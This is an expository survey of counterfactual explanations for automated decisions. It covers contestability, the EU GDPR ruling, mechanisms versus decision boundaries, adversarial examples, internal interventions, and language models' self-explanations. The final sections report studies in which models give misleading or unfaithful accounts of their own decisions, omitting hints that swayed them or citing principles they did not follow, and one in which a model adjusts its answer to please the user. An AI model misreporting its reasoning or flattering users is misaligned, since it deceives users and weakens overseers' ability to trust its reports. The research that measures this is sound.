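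A second reply is that people want advice, which an explanation aimed only at understanding might not give them. This is a good reason to send both an explanation and advice, but it does not justify sending advice alone.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that understanding a decision is enough for someone who wants to challenge it. Suppose an applicant was rejected mainly for a lack of experience, but would also have been accepted if they had been of another race. An explanation that gave only the main reason would help the applicant understand the decision, but leave out the one fact they could use to challenge it.

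### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote separate three purposes that discussions of a "right to explanation" often run together.

| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at issue | Whether anyone should use the model at all | How a person can get a better decision | Whether a past decision should stand |
| Who it concerns | Everyone the model may judge | One person | One person |
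| Relation between the parties | Experts assure the public | Cooperative | Adversarial |
| Who has to do the work | Developers and institutions | The person, with guidance | The person, who has to find the error |

Justification depends on the model's track record, on audits and on whether the model predicts the right thing. For example, a hospital model that predicts health costs may be a poor guide to health needs, and a counterfactual about one patient would not reveal this. Explaining a judgement also does not make it a good one. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn, which explains the trust but does not justify it.

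Huang and Grote discuss information that lets a person demand that a decision be "revoked", which for them includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. It also doesn't have to be an explanation, since a report that the model was very uncertain about a case could be enough.

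Venkatasubramanian and Alfano had drawn a similar distinction under other names. They call it an appeal when someone asks for faulty data to be corrected, and recourse in the narrow sense when someone acts to change a decision based on correct data. They count both as recourse in the broad sense, since both restore a person's ability to plan. Huang and Grote have reason to keep them further apart, because a single counterfactual is unlikely to serve for both advice and complaints. Advice concerns features that people can change, while complaints about discrimination mostly concern features they can't, such as race, sex and age.

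### Which faulty decisions can a counterfactual expose?

Huang and Grote consider three kinds of faulty decision, and counterfactuals work best for discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" is enough to support a complaint by itself. They also discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers turned him down for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. His complaint depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test, but he also has to show that he scored badly because of his illness and that the illness had little bearing on the work.

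The nearest counterfactual may be useless for this purpose. In another example, Kenji is turned down for a job. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that he may base his complaint on the second counterfactual even though it isn't the nearest. They think a person's right to complain shouldn't depend on similarity, because similarity is too hard to define.

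Finding the relevant counterfactual can take many attempts. A non-white woman might still be denied an interview if only her race or only her sex were different, but get one if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of changes as well as single ones. Five yes-or-no features can be changed in 31 ways, and ten in 1,023.

Even this search can miss discrimination that did not change the decision on its own. Suppose Ana had no debts and lost her 10 points because of her nationality. With another nationality she would have scored 38, and the bank would still have refused her. Huang and Grote think it is hard to see how Behm could build a case if the counterfactual about his test were false. By that standard Ana has no case, though the bank marked her down for her nationality. A better test for her would compare two imaginary applicants who both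 earn 32. The one with her nationality would score 30, and the other would score 40 and get the loan.

The second kind of fault arises when a model is accurate in general but relies on a pattern that doesn't fit the person. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, he has good reason to think his prediction is among the 5% that are wrong.

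Ana could be in the same position. Perhaps the bank counts years in the job because people who change jobs often are less likely to repay, but Ana changed jobs only because her previous employer closed. A letter citing her years in the job, rather than her income, would give her something to contest, but she would still have to guess why the bank counts those years. Yaojun needs to know about diet, anaemia and thalassaemia, which is a lot to expect of most patients.

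The third kind is errors in the data, on which Huang and Grote disagree with Wachter and colleagues. European law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but they may have to look through tens of thousands of items to find a mistake. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual shows them which items the decision depended on. Huang and Grote reply that this works only by luck. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. She will spot the mistake if the bank sends her a counterfactual about that ratio, but the bank could just as well send one about something else.

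The same thing can happen with a very short file. Suppose Ana really earns 36 and owes 2, but a clerk has entered 30 and 5. Her true score is 36 + 8 − 4 = 40, so she should get the loan. If the bank's letter says "your income was 30, and 42 would have been enough", she can spot the first error. The letter doesn't mention her debts, so she may not notice the second. If she corrects only her income, she scores 34 and the bank refuses her again. If the bank shows her the whole file and asks her to check it, as Huang and Grote recommend, she can find both errors at once.

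This is plainly the better method with three features, but with tens of thousands of items, a counterfactual could still show people where to look first. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's suggested letter makes some use of this by listing changes that would lead to an approval and inviting people to appeal if they believe the changed details are already true of them. Everyone else gets a date by which to make the changes and reapply. The date matters because advice can expire. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can happen because many people followed the advice and the lender then refitted its model.

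### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote conclude that no procedure can pick one counterfactual that will let everyone contest a faulty decision. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could test whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of another race would have. Otherwise he might be told only that a PhD would have got him the job, which may be true but doesn't help him. Letting people choose the counterfactuals also makes explanation hacking harder and uses facts that only the applicant knows.

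The limit on questions exists because too many answers would reveal the model, and perhaps private details about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote accept that a limit is a compromise, since every extra question improves a person's chance of finding an error. They would let the stakes of the decision influence how many questions people get.

Suppose Ana has no debts, loses 10 points for her nationality and may ask five questions. She first asks about an applicant who differs from her only in nationality, and the bank says it would refuse. She might stop there and conclude that her nationality didn't matter. If she instead uses two more questions to compare applicants who earn 35, one with her nationality and one without, she will learn that the bank would approve only the second. Any income from 32 to 41 would reveal this, but she has to think of asking. If the bank gave her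 scores as well as decisions, her first question would have been enough, because the score would have risen from 28 to 38. Scores would also reveal the bank's formula much faster.

Most applicants would not think of a paired comparison. Huang and Grote compare these applicants to a patient who knows all their own habits but not which one causes their headaches. They suggest that case workers could help applicants choose their questions, as a doctor would help the patient. Institutions could also extend model cards, short documents that describe a model's performance, to list the features that usually matter most.

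All this costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is reasonable. They also acknowledge that better-off people may be quicker to use what they learn to game the model. Their proposal is philosophical, and they have not tested it on real applicants. But it suggests that counterfactuals may cost more than they seemed to, because although a program can produce one in seconds, a person who wants to contest a decision may need several carefully chosen ones and an expert's help.

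### What the law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In many such cases they can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation gave people no binding right to an explanation. Companies had to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general overview of the system. They found no explicit link between this duty and the right to contest. They recommended counterfactuals as a voluntary step beyond what the law required.

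On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union read the regulation differently in case C-203/22, the dispute over the Austrian phone contract. It held that people do have a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can give their view and contest the decision, which they can't fully do without understanding the reasons for it.

The judges wrote that the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says more generally that such information "could in particular be appropriate", but the press release is not binding. In the judgment, the sentence about counterfactuals is in the reasoning, not the formal ruling. A court may therefore accept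 counterfactuals as one form of explanation, but the judgment doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

A single counterfactual may also fall short of the judges' requirement that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. Ana can't learn from "An income of 42 would have been enough" that the bank also used her years in the job and her debts. A slightly longer sentence might meet the requirement: "An income of 42 or five years in the job would have been enough, but having no debts would not." It covers all three features and shows how far her income or her years would have had to change, and that no change to her debts alone would have been enough.

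The judgment fits Huang and Grote's advice on data errors, which is to show people their files. The judges treated access to one's own data, which lets people check that the data is correct, as a separate right from an explanation. They also ruled out a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

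None of this requires advice. Wachter and colleagues noted that the GDPR doesn't directly address how people might get a better result next time, although European data protection authorities had suggested that insurers could give drivers tips on lowering their premiums. The right that the judges described is meant to help people understand and contest decisions. A bank that sent Ana only a feasible plan could therefore help her get the loan without giving her the explanation she is entitled to.

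France has since given consumer credit applicants more rights. According to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), since 20 November 2026 they have been able to ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a human review whenever automated processing plays a part in assessing their creditworthiness, even if it doesn't decide the case alone. Systems that only apply rules and thresholds count, so a formula as simple as the one Ana's bank uses would be covered. The lender can still refuse the loan after the review.

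How much an explanation helps at that stage depends on who makes the new decision and how. Wachter and colleagues describe several possibilities under the GDPR. If a person starts afresh and ignores the algorithm, knowing why it refused Ana will make little practical difference. Knowing why can help if the person considers the algorithm's assessment together with her objections, or if the algorithm runs again on corrected data. In the French review, someone is meant to look at both the file and the complaint. Ana could then point to a wrong entry, or explain that she changed jobs because her employer closed, and the reviewer could check what she said. If she knew only that she needed to earn 12 more, she would have nothing to put in the complaint.

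## Do counterfactuals reveal a model's reasoning or only its decision boundary?

A reviewer handling Ana's complaint may want to know how the bank's software arrived at the refusal. The reviewer can't tell from the statement "An income of 42 would have been enough" whether the software added up a score or did something else.

### Three programs with the same counterfactuals

Suppose the bank's form accepts only whole numbers, with income from 0 to 200, years in the job from 0 to 40, and debt from 0 to 20. That makes 173,061 possible applications. One program works out each applicant's score and compares it with 40. Another always gives the same decision, but it looks up the answer in a table with one row for each possible application, marked "approve" or "refuse".

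The argument against counterfactuals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two programs that give the same output for every input have the same valid counterfactuals.
2. Such programs can work in quite different ways.
3. An account of how a program reached its output must differ if the workings differ.
4. Counterfactuals about inputs and outputs therefore can't show how a program reached its output.

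Two models that give the same output for every possible input have the same valid counterfactuals by definition, because validity depends only on the output for the changed input. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that changing only the last part of a network could alter its counterfactuals while leaving its accuracy almost the same. Counterfactuals can therefore reveal differences between models that accuracy doesn't measure.

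One might object to the second premise that no real model could be a lookup table. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has more possible versions than there are atoms in the universe. But the argument doesn't need a table. A third program could calculate the income each applicant needs:

Needed income = 40 − 4 × years in job + 2 × debts

For Ana this is 40 − 8 + 10 = 42, and she has 30. This program never computes a score, but it makes the same decisions as the other two.

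The third premise holds if the question is about internal workings. Mittelstadt and colleagues call that question transparency and separate it from the question of how and why a model behaved as it did in a particular case. They think most requests for explanations of AI decisions are everyday requests about particular events. If Ana wants to know what her refusal depended on, the answer is the same for all three programs. So the argument is sound, but its conclusion is only about mechanisms.

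### Does an explanation need a mechanism?

We can explain why a lamp came on by saying that someone pressed the switch, without describing the wiring. Similarly, Ana's income is a cause of her refusal in all three programs, because changing it alone would change the decision. According to Baron, counterfactuals provide this kind of partial causal information.

This reply works well for Ana, since all three programs give every applicant the same decision. The mechanism matters more to the people who maintain the software. To raise the threshold to 43, they would change one number in the first program but 1,003 rows of the table. It also matters to auditors, who can't test a large model on every input. An auditor who knows that a program adds up a score can predict its decisions in untested cases, which a handful of counterfactuals doesn't allow.

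### From single cases to a rule

Following James Woodward, Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, requires an explanation to include a generalisation that is at least roughly true, but doesn't require it to describe a mechanism. The generalisation must give the actual output for the actual input, and correctly give a different output for at least one other input. "With two years in the job and debts of 5, the bank approves incomes of 42 or more and refuses lower ones" meets this standard.

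When a baseball breaks a window, Buijsman thinks "it would not have broken if the ball had been slower" seems to explain something only because it suggests a rule, that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. "It would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, because the ball would have dropped before reaching the window, but a listener who doesn't think of gravity learns almost nothing from it.

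People can also infer the wrong rule from a counterfactual. Ana's letter fits both her own bank's formula and the second bank's rule, which considers only income. Buijsman cites the insulin app experiment, in which people shown two example cases with each decision were no better at identifying the decisive factor than people given no explanation. People given a rule were better at identifying it but still no better at predicting the app's advice, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision.

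According to Buijsman, a rule is a deeper explanation if it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise. The bank's table lets us answer all of them, but Buijsman denies that a list of inputs and outputs is a good explanation, partly because its terms are not abstract enough. In one example, a classifier labels a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labels the same picture correctly if the shovel is red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" is probably a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels, because it would also apply to other pictures. On this view, the formula would explain the bank's decisions better than the table, even if the software simply looked up each decision in the table. That seems right for Ana, but not for a programmer looking for a faulty row.

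White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, also start from Woodward. They imagine a bank that turns down a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have approved him if he earned $35,000. He can't tell from this whether his chances would rise steadily with income or jump at exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They conclude that counterfactuals need a supporting equation that relates the features to the output.

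The CLEAR method fits an equation to the model's behaviour near the case and checks it against counterfactuals. In one example, a network gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised this to 57%. The equation predicted 61%, an error of 4 percentage points.

Like a list of feature weights, the equation is only approximate. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that it may also be too complicated for a bank's customers. One counterfactual from an unknown model does "explain little," but how much a counterfactual explains depends on what the listener already knows. Once Ana knew that the bank's formula was a weighted sum, she could work out the whole formula from three counterfactuals.

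### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a picture of a turtle that a classifier labels "rifle". Wachter and colleagues noted that searching for one is nearly the same as searching for a counterfactual. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a model's reasons from counterfactuals, because scattered changes to pixels don't look like reasons.

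Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in meaning. People understand "income" but not the value of a single pixel, so they conclude that explaining image classifiers will require interpreting the network's hidden layers.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier of handwritten digits were always right, we could still take a picture of a 3 and find the most similar picture that it labels 9, and that picture would really show a 9. The classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

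A lesser difference, according to Freiesleben, is that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to serve the attacker, while a counterfactual has to be as close as possible, because a more distant one may include changes that don't affect the decision. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. With the summed distance used earlier, five years in the job would be Ana's only counterfactual, and an income of 42 would be an "alternative". Freiesleben accepts that alternatives can still be relevant explanations.

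The main distinction is convincing, but it depends on the correct label, which is a fact outside the model. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by falsely claiming to have two more pets. We can call the altered application adversarial only if we know that she should not have got the loan, and a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The example also shows that an adversarial example can be informative. If two more pets would change the decision, the model uses the number of pets. That is a flaw in the model, but the counterfactual describes its decision boundary correctly.

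### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test that uses the training data instead of the counterfactual's correct label. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary connects it to a training case that the model correctly puts in the same class. An unjustified one lies in a pocket that contains no such case, so the output there may only reflect how the model happens to fill gaps in its training data.

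Laugel and colleagues looked for these pockets by generating many inputs around each case and grouping those with the other output into chains of near neighbours. They then checked whether each group connected to a real training case. Across four datasets, between 29% and 81% of the cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The 81% figure came from data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

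Search methods often avoid the pockets of unjustified counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals the methods found were justified, depending on the method and dataset, and on the reoffending data at least 94% were. Some models, such as logistic regression, have no such pockets. The model at Ana's bank has none either, because all its approved applications lie on one side of a flat boundary.

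The test is also fairly weak, since the connecting path can be long and winding. Laugel and colleagues mention early results suggesting that adversarial examples pass it. The test uses only outputs and training data, so it can't distinguish the bank's three programs either.

### Changing the model's internal states

We can tell the programs apart by changing values inside them. If we leave Ana's application alone and set the first program's score to 40, that program approves her. The third program has no score, but it approves her if we lower the income it requires from 42 to 30. The table includes neither the score nor the required income. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines this kind of counterfactual as the output the model would have produced if one of its components had taken another value, with everything external held fixed.

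*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a vision network that correctly labelled a photograph "driveway". When the researchers replaced the network's internal representation of the road with that of a building, without changing the photograph, the label became "apartment building".

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to intervene on a model's representation using both the predicted class and the foil, the alternative it is compared with. Just before its output, a typical classifier represents the input as a list of numbers and scores each class by a weighted sum of them. Suppose the list is (5, 1), the weights for "crow" are (2, 3) and those for "magpie" are (2, −1). "Crow" scores 13 and "magpie" scores 9. The first number adds 10 to both scores, so it can't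 explain why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie". Subtracting the "magpie" weights from the "crow" weights gives (0, 4), the direction that separates the two classes. The method keeps only the part of the representation that lies along this direction.

The researchers then removed a concept from the representation and measured how far the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil fell. One of their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they removed the information about whether all the main words of one sentence also appear in the other, the share for "follows" fell by 0.433 against "neither", but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". Word overlap therefore helps explain why the model chose "follows" over "neither", but hardly explains why it chose "follows" over "contradicts".

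Another model predicted people's professions from short biographies. Removing gender information from the model's internal representations had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. Masking names and pronouns in the text lowered the same measure by only about 0.105. Other words may still have revealed gender, or editing the representations may have erased more than gender.

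The method covers only the last layer and removes only information that a linear classifier could detect. If removing a concept has no effect, an earlier layer may still have used it.

### Tracing a suggestion through a language model

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers asked two models whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user suggested that the writer was.

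Comparing two freely written answers is difficult, because a model's wording varies from one run to the next. The researchers therefore proceeded as follows:

1. They kept one written answer fixed and ran the model on it twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt. At each position they compared the probabilities of possible next tokens.
2. They trained a small add-on to alter the model's internal states halfway through the network, so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other.
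3. They worked out which of these alterations mattered most.
4. They removed the add-on and tested those positions in the original model, by copying internal states from one run into the other. This is called activation patching.

| | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Answers found to mention the suggestion, out of 500 | 4 | 113 |
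| Share of the suggestion's effect that patching recovered | 16.2% | 19.3% |

Most of the positions that mattered were in the question or at filler tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Patching them recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the effect as patching the same number of random positions. In one example, patching made the model more likely to write that an author felt "guilt" rather than "suspicious". Nobody could have found these positions by changing the prompt alone or by reading the answers, which rarely mentioned the suggestion.

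However, more than 80% of the effect remains unaccounted for, and the study covers only one kind of suggestion. Tracing an influence through the model also doesn't show what the model computes along the way. According to Im and colleagues, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools that read a model's internal states were no better than its written reasoning for predicting how it would behave under changed prompts.

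### Right answer, wrong mechanism

Internal interventions have a problem similar to adversarial examples. Suppose the bank's first program contains an old test routine that approves any score above 1,000, which no real applicant could reach. If an engineer sets Ana's score to 2,000, the program approves her, but through a routine that plays no part in real decisions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push internal states outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate hidden pathways. Copying states from real runs, as Im and colleagues did, doesn't remove the risk, because the model may never produce the resulting mixture of two runs by itself.

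Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily interventions on a model's internal states could mislead researchers. They planted extra pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. One common method learns which part of an internal state to swap to change the answer. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of this method's successes came mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range or used new units. The study also tried two standard ways to measure how unusual an altered state is, and both were worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes.

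Their own test restricts later units to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but poorly on the larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setting, where the researchers kept the method from using the part of the state that carries the real information. The low GPT-2 and Pythia figures are encouraging, but they can't rule out pathways that keep every unit within its usual range.

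## Can language models explain their own decisions counterfactually?

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse", and that its answers match the formula's for every application. The bank could then ask the model what change to Ana's application would have led it to approve her. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To check it, the bank gives the model the changed application in a new conversation and sees whether the answer is now "approve". The conversation must be new because the earlier refusal and the request for a change could influence the second answer.

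An outside search program runs the model on many altered applications and keeps one that changes the decision. A model that explains its own decision normally doesn't run these tests. It has to predict how it would answer an altered application, and if the prediction is wrong, it gives Ana a fluent but false explanation.

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model has found the smallest change that would alter its decision, because the possible changes are endless. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by turning small tables into text. In one task, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, with 80 ages and 24 levels of education giving 1,920 possible people. In the other two, it predicted whether a house cost more than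 $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient had heart disease (1,936 possible patients). Each model made a prediction for every case, so the researchers could look up whether a suggested change would alter the prediction and which change was the smallest that did.

They measured distance as follows:

Distance = average over all features of (change in the feature ÷ the feature's full range)

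Suppose again that the bank's form accepts incomes up to 200, up to 40 years in the job and debts up to 20. Ana's nearest counterfactual on this measure is an income of 42, at a distance of (12 ÷ 200) ÷ 3 = 0.02. If the model suggested an income of 200, 40 years in the job and no debts, the distance would be 0.68. The excess distance, which is how much further away the suggestion is than the nearest counterfactual, would be 0.66. An income of 35 would be a smaller change than 42, but it isn't valid.

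The researchers first asked seven models for any change that would alter their answer. Separately, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how they would measure it. The table shows averages over the seven models. Excess distance is calculated only for valid suggestions.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, any change | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid, smallest change | 36% | 20% | 27% |
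| Excess distance, any change | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, smallest change | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact nearest found, smallest change | 18% | 12% | 14% |

When the models could suggest any change, they usually gave valid answers but made much larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million.

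When the models had to find the smallest change, most of their suggestions were invalid. The valid ones were close to the minimum, but mainly because they came from cases already near the decision boundary. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on the income task, at 67%, but its validity was only 18% on house prices and 23% on heart disease.

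The task partly creates this trade-off between validity and minimality, because a suggestion meant to just reach the boundary fails if it falls even slightly short. But if the models had overshot the boundary as often as they fell short of it, about half their suggestions would have worked. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that the models tended to change too little.

The models came out between 2024 and April 2025, and the newest are o3 and GPT-4.1. The results therefore don't establish a limit for current models.

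### Why the models missed the boundary

Mayne and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first was that the models had no stable boundary to find. To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings, and its answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary. Ninety-one percent of the suggestions that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings, so instability explains few of the errors.

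The models might also have been unable to calculate the distance. In a separate test, they had to pick which of four houses was nearest to a given one. The three models trained to reason at length before answering were right at least 98% of the time, and o3 never made a mistake. The other four scored between 58% and 72%. Poor arithmetic may have contributed to those four models' failures, but it can't explain o3's.

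The remaining possibility was that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt to do so. In one sample, the model had judged an 8,000-square-foot house to be worth more than $1.5 million. To lower the price, it reasoned that large houses and extra bathrooms usually cost more, then cut the area to 2,000 square feet and removed two bathrooms and a floor. It never considered what its own answer would be for a 7,000-square-foot house.

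The researchers then gave this model a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and its predictions were often wrong. They point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. This explanation seems plausible, though they tested the plan on only one model and one dataset.

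### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that success depended heavily on model size. They tested ten open models from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on two tasks, judging whether a film review was positive or negative and whether a statement followed from a paragraph. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and judged the edited text afresh. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over three ways of asking for the edit.

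| | Smallest model (1 or 1.5 billion parameters) | 7 or 8 billion | Largest model (70 or 72 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4% | 90% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% | 74% | 87% |
| Statements, Llama | 20% | 63% | 88% |
| Statements, Qwen | 51% | 84% | 94% |

The success rate of edits rose by about 12 percentage points on average with each doubling in model size. Much of the gain came among the smaller models, and the Llama models stopped improving on film reviews after 8 billion parameters. Larger models' edits were also more likely to change words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

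The two studies conflict less than they seem to. All the models Mayne and colleagues tested had at least 27 billion parameters or were leading commercial systems, so they were probably past the range where size helps most. When changes were unrestricted, 96% to 98% of these models' counterfactuals were valid, which is also close to the success rates of the largest models in the other study.

The larger difference is in the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B changed its own answer in 82% to 96% of the text cases, depending on the task and the wording of the request. The closely related Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in only 10% to 25% of the table cases when it had to find the smallest change. To reverse its verdict on a film review, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", and almost any reader would agree that the review is now more positive. The model needs to understand reviews but needs to know little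 about itself. With house prices, it has to find the point at which its own answer changes, which it can't work out from general knowledge.

The measures differ too. Kalyvas and colleagues recorded how much of the original text remained, but nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked for each review. An edit that replaces four words may look small even if replacing one would have been enough.

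They also asked the models to list the words responsible for their answer and then change only words from that list. Of the three ways of asking, this produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the best match with the human annotators' evidence also in 15. But it didn't reliably improve the edits' success rate, which was higher than with the plain request in 11 combinations and lower in 9, including both tasks for the two largest Qwen models. A bank that judged explanations by how sensible they looked could therefore choose the wrong method.

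Kalyvas and colleagues recommend testing such explanations instead of assuming they are right. Ana's bank would need to run the model once more per letter. That run would show that an income of 35 is too low, but not that 200 is higher than necessary, so the bank would also need to try smaller changes, much as a search program does.

### Do self-explanations help predict behaviour?

A model might describe roughly what its answers depend on even if it can't locate the boundary. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary written explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model saw a case, the first model's answer and a similar case from real data that differed in at most two features. It predicted the first model's answer to the similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is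 the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Gains rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial models, which again suggests that size matters mainly for weaker models.

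Part of this gain could come from any sensible explanation, regardless of its source. Replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Models seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain didn't depend on it.

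About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

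This test is easier than finding the nearest counterfactual, because someone else supplies the changed case. Ana might learn from an explanation that more income helps without learning how much she needs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) adds that tests based only on outputs measure whether a model is self-consistent, not whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

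### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could add a reward for accurate self-prediction if ordinary training doesn't provide one. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) did this for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Hase and Potts added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction was right. Training then made the versions that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

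On one dataset, the share of influential hints that the second model could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The training didn't aim to remove the hints' influence, and one trained model wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, then did so.

The benefits were narrow. For more varied changes to the questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points, and training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Hints against an answer also remained hard to detect. Before training, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did no better than one with 4 billion, but it gained more from training.

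A model can also learn to detect an influence on its decision but still leave it out of its explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted single words into questions for two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" changes the model's view of Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit. Training on correct yes-or-no answers taught the models to recognise when a word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the models explained their decisions freely, they still tended not to mention the word.

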